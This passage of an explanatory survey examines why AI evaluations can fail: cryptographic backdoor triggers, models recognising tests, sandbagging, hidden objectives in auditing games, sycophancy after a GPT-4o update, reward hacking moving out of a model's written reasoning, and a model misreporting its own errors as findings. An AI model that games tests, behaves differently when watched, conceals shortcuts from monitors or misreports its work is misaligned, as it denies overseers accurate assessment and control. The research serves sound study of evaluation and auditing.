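Suppose 1 in 10,000 test inputs and 1 in 5 deployment inputs meet the condition, and the unsafe model always causes harm when it is met. The harm rate in use is then 20% for the unsafe model and 0% for the safe one. With 1,000 tests, the chance of missing the condition entirely is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, and the formula gives an expected error of at least 4.5 percentage points. The actual expected error is larger. An evaluator who sees no failures, and knows the rate is either 0% or 20%, can minimise the worst-case error only by guessing 10%, which is off by 10 points in both cases.

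On average, it takes 1/ε = 10,000 tests to encounter the condition once. To encounter it at least once with probability 1 − η takes about ln(1/η)/ε tests, which is roughly 30,000 for a probability of 95% (the rule of three, solved for the number of tests) and 46,000 for 99%.

Even tests that include the condition don't establish the failure rate in use on their own. After 30,000 tests, the evaluator would probably have seen a handful of failures and would estimate a failure rate of about 0.01%. To predict the 20% failure rate in use, the evaluator also needs to know that the condition is 2,000 times as common in use as in the tests. Someone who already suspects that snow is a problem can test the car in snow and needs far fewer tests.

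### Choosing tests in response to results

A skilled evaluator chooses each test in the light of earlier ones. To find out how much this can help, Srivastava scatters the dangerous condition at random among all possible inputs, so that any new input meets it with probability ε, however the evaluator picks it. For some model of this kind, the expected error after m tests is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

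With 1,000 tests, ε = 1/10,000 and L = 1, this is only about 0.002 percentage points. The formula contains ε instead of δ because a randomly scattered condition is, on average, as rare in use as in the test. No strategy can find such a condition quickly, but it also does little damage. We therefore learn little from the result about conditions like snow, which are common in use and which an evaluator might think of.

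Cryptography can make a trigger for misbehaviour practically impossible to find, even though every deployment input contains it. In Srivastava's construction, each input consists of a puzzle and a proposed solution, and the model misbehaves only if the solution is correct. The puzzle is easy to make from its solution but practically impossible to solve without a secret key. Whoever deploys the model holds the key and includes a correct solution in every input. An evaluator with limited computing power and no key has almost no chance of finding an input that triggers the misbehaviour.

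The result relies on an unproved but standard assumption in cryptography and on strict limits on the evaluator. An evaluator who could make puzzles could start from a solution, and one who obtained a single recorded deployment input could try it. Inspecting the model's internals, which Srivastava analyses separately, is another way to avoid the problem. The construction is therefore a warning about sabotage by someone who controls the deployment, but it doesn't suggest that ordinary faults are impossible to find.

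### Agents that act on a world model

Assumptions about how an agent makes decisions provide a different kind of link. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent chooses whatever has the best expected outcome according to its *world model*, a representation of causes and effects. It also assumes that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its world model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where people have observed it. Observers know these effects and what the agent is trying to achieve, but they can't see the world model.

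The agent is *weakly predictable* in a new setting if observers can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if observers can rule out the dangerous decisions.

In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. During training, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment B works for all of these patients and A works for half of them. The AI is then used in a clinic where every patient takes a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Which treatment will it choose?

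The 40% of patients whose blood pressure was healthy anyway contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B's overall lead. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once their blood pressure is healthy. The AI's world model might predict that only A works for them or that only B does. B's overall lead, according to the world model, could therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Since the lead could be negative or positive, observers can't rule out either treatment.

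Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when someone fixes a known variable at a known value. When, as in this example, the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, one treatment's lead among patients with healthy blood pressure has to outweigh the other's largest possible lead among the rest. This is possible only if more than half the training patients already had healthy blood pressure. If 80% did, and the treatments worked as before, B's lead would be at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so observers could rule out A.

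Theorem 2 shows that observing the agent in several environments narrows the range. But Theorem 3 shows that if the agent learns only that part of its environment has changed, not how, observers can't rule out any decision, however much they have seen. Treatment B's lead over the other treatment could then be anything from −1 to 1. Some data from the new environment can narrow this range. In one version of the example, the share of patients with one blood pressure reading rises from 40% to 90% for unknown reasons. Knowing the new share raises the lower limit on B's lead from −1 to −0.55.

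The assumptions are demanding, so Bellot and colleagues also calculate what happens when they hold only approximately. If the probabilities in the AI's world model can be off by up to 0.1, B's lead in the original example could be anywhere from −0.55 to 0.88, instead of −0.4 to 0.8. If the AI pursues its own idea of health, which counts at least 90% of truly healthy outcomes as healthy, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If nothing connects the AI's goal to the outcomes that observers measure, the range is again −1 to 1. Predictions about new settings therefore depend on knowing the AI's goal, and, as described at the start, Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone doesn't reveal it.

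### How well do models recognise tests?

A language model can behave differently in tests than in use if it detects the difference. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. They asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from, and used the share of "test" answers as a score.

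They report each model's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model had the highest value.

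Given these figures, the √(2I) limit guarantees little for such tests. If J is the largest gap, at any score cutoff, between the rates at which a model flags tests and real use, its AUROC can be at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2, so an AUROC of 0.89 requires a J of at least 0.53. The √(2I) limit on differences in behaviour can't be smaller than J, so it permits a harm rate more than 50 percentage points higher in use than in tests. The actual difference could be smaller, because a model that can recognise a test need not act on it.

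Li and colleagues ask the model directly, so they regard the AUROC as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, but this assumes that the model answers honestly. Their transcripts also include the replies, so a model partway through a conversation has less information. The real transcripts come from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic. Transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model that judged them. Such differences between the models that wrote the transcripts explained about 11% of the variation in scores on real transcripts.

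An evaluator could try to reduce I by building tests from real conversations. Researchers at OpenAI proposed removing the last reply from a recorded conversation and having the tested model write a new one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages, but the identity of the model in the original conversation still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in scores. They recommend using real conversations from the tested model's family.

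A model's unprompted remarks are a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for two successive models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The rate at which the models identified tests when asked after an interaction rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, but the rate at which they mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

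Anthropic has since used readings of its models' internal states to look for cases where recognising a test affects their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The share was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic doesn't report whether recognition made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't use the 43% to correct the audit's other results.

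### Does recognition change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes dangerous tasks for simulated robots, found suspicion of a test in the models' visible reasoning in 19% of episodes that required a single response and in 6% of those where the model controlled a robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused this difference, because a model might be more likely to suspect a test when the danger is obvious. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct behaviour, but it carried out the instruction.

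*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It cites another which found that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. A high AUROC for recognising tests is therefore weak evidence by itself that test results are misleading.

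An experiment can separate cause from correlation by changing only the cue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who always included that line would have measured a cheating rate for Fable 5.2 about a fifth of the rate without it.

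This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests. A model that is told about a test may also behave differently from one that infers it from subtle signs. But any evaluator can repeat the comparison with other cues, and the two rates are ordinary summary statistics. The difference between them measures the effect of the cue that the evaluator changed, but not the effect of cues that nobody has noticed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that, in at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

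## Do tests that look inside the model add anything?

An evaluator with access to the model's internals can examine its *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes on the way from an input to a response. So far, test functions have depended only on the input and the response. If they can also depend on the activations, the test family becomes much larger, and an evaluator can sometimes tell apart two models that respond identically to every test input.

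### What an internal test can show

Suppose two models refuse every harmful request in a test, one because the requests are harmful and the other only because they look like part of a test. If some of the second model's activations track the signs of a test, the evaluator can switch them off and see whether the refusals stop.

Activations narrow down which models could have produced the observed responses, and therefore what the model might do on other inputs. They add nothing to what the evaluator knows about the policy on the tested inputs, because the responses already show it. Predicting behaviour on other inputs still requires an assumption that links it to how the network works on the tested ones. If a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, the part of the network that detects the phrase may stay inactive throughout the test. The activations would then look normal, and the evaluator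 would have to find the mechanism in the weights.

An internal difference may also have no effect on behaviour. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the list of activations but leaves every response the same.

### Why alignment may need internal evidence

Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* distinguishes capability tests, which measure what a model could do if it tried, from alignment tests, which measure what it would try to do. A model might deliberately underperform on a capability test. The evaluator can counter this by first training the model on examples of the same task, which should remove the underperformance. Hubinger expects this to work until models are well beyond human ability, because a model could resist only by controlling how training changes it.

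The same remedy doesn't work for alignment. Once an evaluator has trained a model to do something, the model's behaviour no longer shows whether it would have done so by default. That leaves tests without such training, and a model trying to look aligned can pass those by giving the right answers. Making the tests more realistic has limits, because some signs of real use are easy for a model to check but hard for an evaluator to fake. Hubinger cites Paul Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored.

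Hubinger concludes that judging alignment will probably require evidence about how the model works internally. He names the assumption that would make each of the other kinds of test trustworthy, but for tests that look inside the model he writes only question marks, because nobody knew how to measure how well we understand a model. His argument is about models that try to deceive their evaluators. But behavioural tests can find many ordinary faults, such as a tendency to invent citations, without access to the model's activations.

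### Can we always tell two mechanisms apart?

Internal access helps only if there is a practical way to recognise a bad mechanism. The Alignment Research Center's essay *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the difficulty with Fermat's test for prime numbers. The test checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n, for a random a below n. Every prime passes. Most composite numbers fail for some a, but rare ones called Carmichael numbers pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 561 − 1 is divisible by 3 − 1, 11 − 1 and 17 − 1.

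A number can therefore pass either because it is prime or because it is a Carmichael number. Someone who searches for a passing number with some other rare property may get a Carmichael number without noticing. ARC is concerned about a similar problem with an AI that chooses actions because it predicts that cameras will show happy people. The prediction could be right because the people are happy or because someone has tampered with the cameras.

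There is a better test for primes. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves the remainder 1, and dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, so 67² also leaves 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 can't be prime. ARC hoped that there is always an efficient way to tell sufficiently different mechanisms apart, and knew of no clear counterexample. But mathematicians had Fermat's test for a long time before they found better ones, and there is no obvious way to derive the better tests from it automatically. The essay gives about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

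Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect some hidden behaviours, even with full access to the weights.

### How many samples does a probe need?

A *probe* is a simple program that reads a model's activations and reports whether some condition holds. Srivastava, whose lower bounds for behavioural tests appeared in the last section, also analyses an evaluator with a probe for the condition that triggers harm. Let α₁ be the share of inputs meeting the condition that the probe flags, and α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone. The probe's quality is

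γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1,

which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect probe. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input has a quality of 0.8.

If a share p of deployment inputs meets the condition, the probe flags a share q = γp + 1 − α₀ of them, so the evaluator can calculate p = (q − 1 + α₀)/γ. With the 90% probe, a flag rate of 26% means that p is 20%. The harm rate in use is then pℓ₁ + (1 − p)ℓ₀, where ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the harm rates with and without the condition. Srivastava's theorem states that an evaluator can estimate this rate to within e, with a probability of at least 1 − η, from

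m ≥ (18/(γ²e²)) ln(12/η)

deployment inputs and the same number of test inputs. For γ = 0.8, e = 0.05 and η = 0.05, the first factor is 11,250 and the logarithm is about 5.5, so the evaluator needs about 62,000 of each.

However, Srivastava's behavioural evaluators had no sample of deployment inputs, while the evaluator with the probe does. Anyone with such a sample can run the model on it and grade the responses. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 graded responses are enough to estimate the harm rate to within 5 percentage points with the same confidence, without a probe. The improvement over behavioural tests therefore doesn't come from internal access alone. A probe could still be useful for checking far more traffic than anyone can grade.

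The figure of 62,000 is also doubtful, because the formula doesn't depend on how rare the condition is in the test. If 1 in 10,000 test inputs meets the condition, 62,000 inputs include about six such cases, too few to estimate ℓ₁ to within a few points even with a perfect probe. The error is in the proof's correction for ℓ₁, which omits a factor of p.

The evaluator also has to know how accurate the probe is on deployment inputs. Suppose the probe wrongly flags 20% of harmless inputs in deployment, rather than the 10% measured earlier. Even if no deployment input meets the condition, the evaluator will calculate that 12.5% do.

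### Auditing games with human teams

Researchers can test how much internal access helps by planting a behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit the reward models that grade responses during training, and then trained it to conceal this. Teams with different levels of access investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that teams did so partly by inspecting features from *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into components that people can often label. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no internal access, in which the model writes the user's next message and may reveal what it has learned to hide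 as an assistant. With only four teams, it is hard to tell how much the results depended on the tools and how much on the skill of the people using them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game. One team prepared five models, some of which concealed their abilities on certain tests. A second team, using the models' responses and probes, classified only one of the five correctly. The probes did better than the behavioural methods and pointed to one of the concealing models, but they also raised false alarms on harmless models that the first team had given odd habits as decoys.

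When the second team could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored every concealing model to full performance, which is consistent with Hubinger's argument. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it is more reliable for measuring capability than for detecting concealment.

Models that don't hide their behaviour are easier to catch. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on models trained to sabotage the company openly. A human working with an AI agent identified three saboteurs and didn't flag either of two harmless models.

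### Repeating the game with AI agents

AI agents can play such games many times, which allows a fairer comparison of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Their agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

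The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The three best additional tools needed no access to the model's internals. Another model wrote many varied prompts, and the tested model continued them as plain text (58.0% success), wrote the user's side of a conversation (53.2%) or completed a response whose first words were fixed (51.6%).

Internal tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, the five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. One tool, which pushed the models' activations in the direction of honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%, because the models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed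 up on these false confessions.

Sometimes the agent had good evidence but didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only produced the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and coding. The success rates therefore depend on the agent's skill as well as the information from the tools. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might make better use of the same tools.

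### The same ten examples for everyone

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. They trained some copies to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. Every agent saw the same ten decisions and had to predict others, so differences in questioning couldn't affect the comparison. Some agents also received the output of a tool that looks inside the model or the tested model's explanation of its decisions.

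| Additional information | Truthful models | Models trained without explanations | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

*Relevance patching* traces a decision back through the network to estimate how much each fact contributed to it. It was the best internal tool, adding 4 to 5 points when the model's explanation was missing or false. When the explanation was truthful, asking for it worked better than relevance patching. Most other internal tools added almost nothing, apparently because they mainly showed which facts the network represented rather than which ones affected the decision.

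Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what internal access can add. Let I be the information that a tool's output gives about the model's decision on a new input, beyond what the earlier decisions, the explanation and the new input already provide. The output can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(I/2). Raising it by 5 percentage points takes at least 0.005 nats, while a fair yes-or-no decision carries about 0.69 nats. A tool that only repeats what the responses already show can't improve the best possible prediction.

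In this experiment, the useful information was how the decision would change if the facts were different, which an evaluator could also learn by testing more inputs. Relevance patching added about 10 points when the agents saw only three decisions, and its advantage shrank as they saw more. Internal access can therefore partly replace additional tests, and is most useful when tests are expensive.

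### How realistic are the planted behaviours?

All these comparisons depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that, for most behaviours and tools, success differed substantially between models trained in different ways to do the same thing. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, suspect that damage from training is part of the reason. They retrained 80 of the Pando models with a method that better preserved the models' general abilities. The *logit lens*, an internal tool that translates activations at intermediate layers into likely words, improved most on the models whose abilities had recovered most. Damage to the test models may therefore explain some of the poor results for internal tools, although this evidence is only correlational.

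Wang and colleagues then gave 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B a bias related to the patient's race, gender or age when answering medical questions. The auditing agent found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three internal tools helped with the racial bias, but one of them lowered the agent's average score on the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Without internal tools, the agent did much better on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

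In this experiment and in AuditBench, internal tools helped most where the behaviour was already easiest to find. Hubinger's case for them rests on the opposite situation, in which a model is actively hiding its aims. In their survey of this research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

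## Do real models with matching scores behave differently?

In the auditing games, researchers planted the differences between models. Ordinary training can also unintentionally produce models that get the same scores but behave differently. To find such a difference, an evaluator has to know whether it lies in a behaviour nobody measured, in a group of inputs whose results the average hides, or in inputs outside the test.

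### Fifty classifiers with one test score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the initial weights.

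The 50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and about half a point apart on ordinary ones.

Here the gap came from changing the inputs. A program can pixelate test images, so the extra statistic would be easy to add once someone had thought of it. But a developer who used it to choose the best copy would still have no guarantee of how that copy would perform on photographs taken in snow or with an unfamiliar camera.

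### The same accuracy on different questions

Language models with matching scores can differ even on the tested inputs. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, then report that its accuracy has barely changed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses published results for individual questions to make 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

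Let L be the share of questions that only the first model gets right and G the share that only the second gets right. Accuracy changes by G − L, so equal gains and losses cancel. Singh also reports the *churn*, G + L, which is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right.

In a separate experiment, Singh applied two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, to a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested both versions on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The GPTQ version scored 74.28% and the AWQ version 73.70%. Given only these accuracies, the churn could be anything from 0.58% to 52.02%. The GPTQ version alone solved 9.12% of the problems and the AWQ version alone solved another 8.54%, so the churn was 17.66%. A customer who switched from GPTQ to AWQ would see almost the same accuracy but lose the right answer to about one problem in eleven.

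Churn was 30 times the accuracy gap in this comparison, the most extreme of eight, and the median was 13 times. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and in five of the eight comparisons a different sample was enough to change which method scored higher.

If the first model's results are recorded, churn is an ordinary summary statistic of the second model. Its test function gives 1 when exactly one of the two models answers a question correctly, and 0 otherwise. Because zero is the lowest possible value, zero churn determines which questions the second model gets right, but not which wrong answers it gives to the rest.

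The gap therefore came from hidden subgroups, the questions that only one of the models gets right. An evaluator can compute the statistic that exposes the gap from answers already graded. Yet when Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, none of the sources had released question-by-question results or stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

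Churn also determines how many questions such a claim requires. On each question, the difference between the two models' marks is 1, −1 or 0, and its variance equals the churn c when gains and losses balance. To show at the usual 5% level that two accuracies are within m of each other, with an 80% chance of success if they are in fact equal, an evaluator needs about

n = 6.18 c / m²

questions. With c = 0.1766 and m = 0.02, that is about 2,730, nearly three times as many as the experiment used. Harder tests don't necessarily need more questions. For the same margin, Singh calculates 2,164 questions for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 749 for the harder science test GPQA, because compression typically changes fewer results on GPQA.

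### When a changed answer matters

Some churn may be due to chance, like the mixed labels in Larsen's refusal tests, so an evaluator should also measure how much the original model disagrees with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) includes a control of this kind, in which a compressed copy drafts the text and the full model checks it. In theory, this should leave the output unchanged, so any measured difference points to a fault in the software. Graders also add noise. The paper cites an experiment in which a grader compared each pair of responses fifty times, and its preference flipped on 13.6% of trials on average.

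Whether real changes matter depends on how the model is used. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines 802 compressed or otherwise altered configurations and finds that faithfulness to the original model and accuracy on tasks can diverge. A company that wants correct answers may not mind if the compressed model gets different questions right, but one that has tested its software against the original model's exact outputs probably will. There is also some evidence that changed answers are a warning sign for quality. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* reports earlier work in which compressed models with many changed answers did worse at free-form writing, as judged by GPT-4.

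A model's underlying scores for possible answers can shift before any answer changes. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, compressed a model that answers questions about pictures, and only 265 of 9,000 answers changed. But compression could still shift the model's scores for "yes" and "no" towards the scores it gives when the picture is replaced with averaged data. If a system samples its answers from these scores, such a shift changes its policy, and enough repeated samples would reveal the change. A system that always outputs the higher-scoring answer keeps the same policy until that answer flips.

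The same policy can also get different scores. Singh took one uncompressed model's outputs on the mathematics problems and changed only the rule that extracts the final answer, which raised the measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%. An evaluator who compares scores from two reports therefore has to check that both used the same test function.

### A tie on the index and a gap at work

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, a record when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported it in *The Epoch Brief*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others tasks that Epoch's staff do. The work was graded by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below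 Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains how an earlier round was graded. Each task, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, has a list of requirements that Epoch would also use to judge an employee's work. The grade is the share of requirements that the model's work meets, so only 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

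In that earlier round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives their index scores as 166 and 164, which are also close. Both pairs of models therefore had nearly equal index scores, but only the earlier pair performed equally well on the work tasks. If the two rounds of grading are comparable, OpenAI's newer model also gained on the index without improving at these tasks.

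The gap came mainly from behaviour that the index measures poorly. Benchmarks tend to use tasks whose answers are easy to grade, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A model has little opportunity to make this kind of mistake on a benchmark question with one correct answer.

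Epoch already had a statistic that would have raised suspicion. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the overall index, but Lee's breakdown by field shows it three points behind in software engineering, at 164 to 167. This breakdown needs no new tests, but it can't show how well a model plans an experiment. Measuring that takes people who can judge the work, which is slower and more expensive, though a company about to delegate such work to a model could reasonably afford it for a few tasks.

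The 17-point gap doesn't show that Claude Fable 5.2 is the better worker in general. The tasks come from one organisation, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 other tasks from 11 fields, though it rates the model poor at software engineering. A model can also score 65% by meeting the easy requirements of every task, so that score doesn't mean it is 65% of the way to replacing an employee.

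### An update that users liked

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company measured before releasing the update. OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and ran safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. It also tried the update on a small number of real users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use. The results generally looked good. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were already studying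 related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it.

Approval was a poor measure here because flattery can raise it. Suppose users approve of 90% of flattering replies and 80% of frank ones. A model that flatters in 10% of its replies gets an approval rate of 81%, and one that flatters in half of them gets 85%. A third model could also reach 85% by flattering in 10% of its replies and making the frank ones slightly more useful, so the approval rate can't separate it from the second. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in training, so the update was partly optimised for the kind of approval the trial then measured.

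The release tests didn't measure the behaviour. Different inputs are not the main explanation, since the trial involved real users. Measuring the behaviour would have taken little work. For example, an evaluator could ask the model a few hundred questions twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and compare how often it endorses each opinion. The same test on the previous version would have shown whether the update made the behaviour worse.

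OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when user trials look good, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions. These are not averages of any defined test function, but testers can notice a behaviour that nobody has thought to define. However, vague unease about a harmless change could now delay a release.

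### Shortcuts that moved out of sight

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which one statistic improved while the behaviour it seemed to track got worse. The behaviour was *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in the grading of its training tasks instead of solving them properly. During the run, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

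*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model was giving up shortcuts.

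If we assume that the 26% increase applies to all hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while open hacks fell by only a tenth, from about 89 to 80. The frequency of the terms fell much further than that, so it was a poor measure even of open hacks.

The model could avoid the penalty by hacking less or by writing about it less, and the frequency of the terms doesn't distinguish between the two. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The experiment was a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

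The statistic measured what the model wrote about its conduct, not the conduct itself. Google could detect the difference because it also examined the solutions. Examining solutions is practical when a program can recognise a shortcut, such as code that returns the expected test results without doing the calculation. It is harder for tasks such as research, where an expert may need hours to find the fault.

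Evaluators can also measure how well a model controls what it writes in its reasoning, which affects how much they can learn by reading that reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures this control, did not yet exist.

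## Does training favour good policies among those that match?

The uniqueness theorems show that bad policies often have the same statistics as good ones. But training doesn't pick at random among the policies that match, so the theorems don't show that it is likely to produce a bad one.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained classifiers to get their training data right and a second set of data wrong. These "poisoned" classifiers were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training also fitted the training data perfectly, and it scored 98.5% on new data. Bad matches existed, some with weights close to those of the good classifier, but in this experiment training found them only when the researchers also trained for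 errors on the second set.

### The closest match to a base model

Developers usually start from a base model and adjust it. One possible selection rule is that the adjustment changes the policy as little as it can while giving the statistics their required values. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, used this rule to control what a language model writes. They measure the size of the change by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

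D(c‖a) = Σ c(y) ln(c(y)/a(y)),

where a(y) is the base model's probability of response y and c(y) is the new policy's. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

Khalifa and colleagues use a theorem from information geometry, which states that exactly one matching policy is closest to the base model. Unless the required values are extreme, it has the form

p(y) = a(y) exp(λ₁f₁(y) + λ₂f₂(y) + …) / Z.

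The numbers λₖ give each test function fₖ its required average, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the required averages are extreme, some responses may get probability zero.

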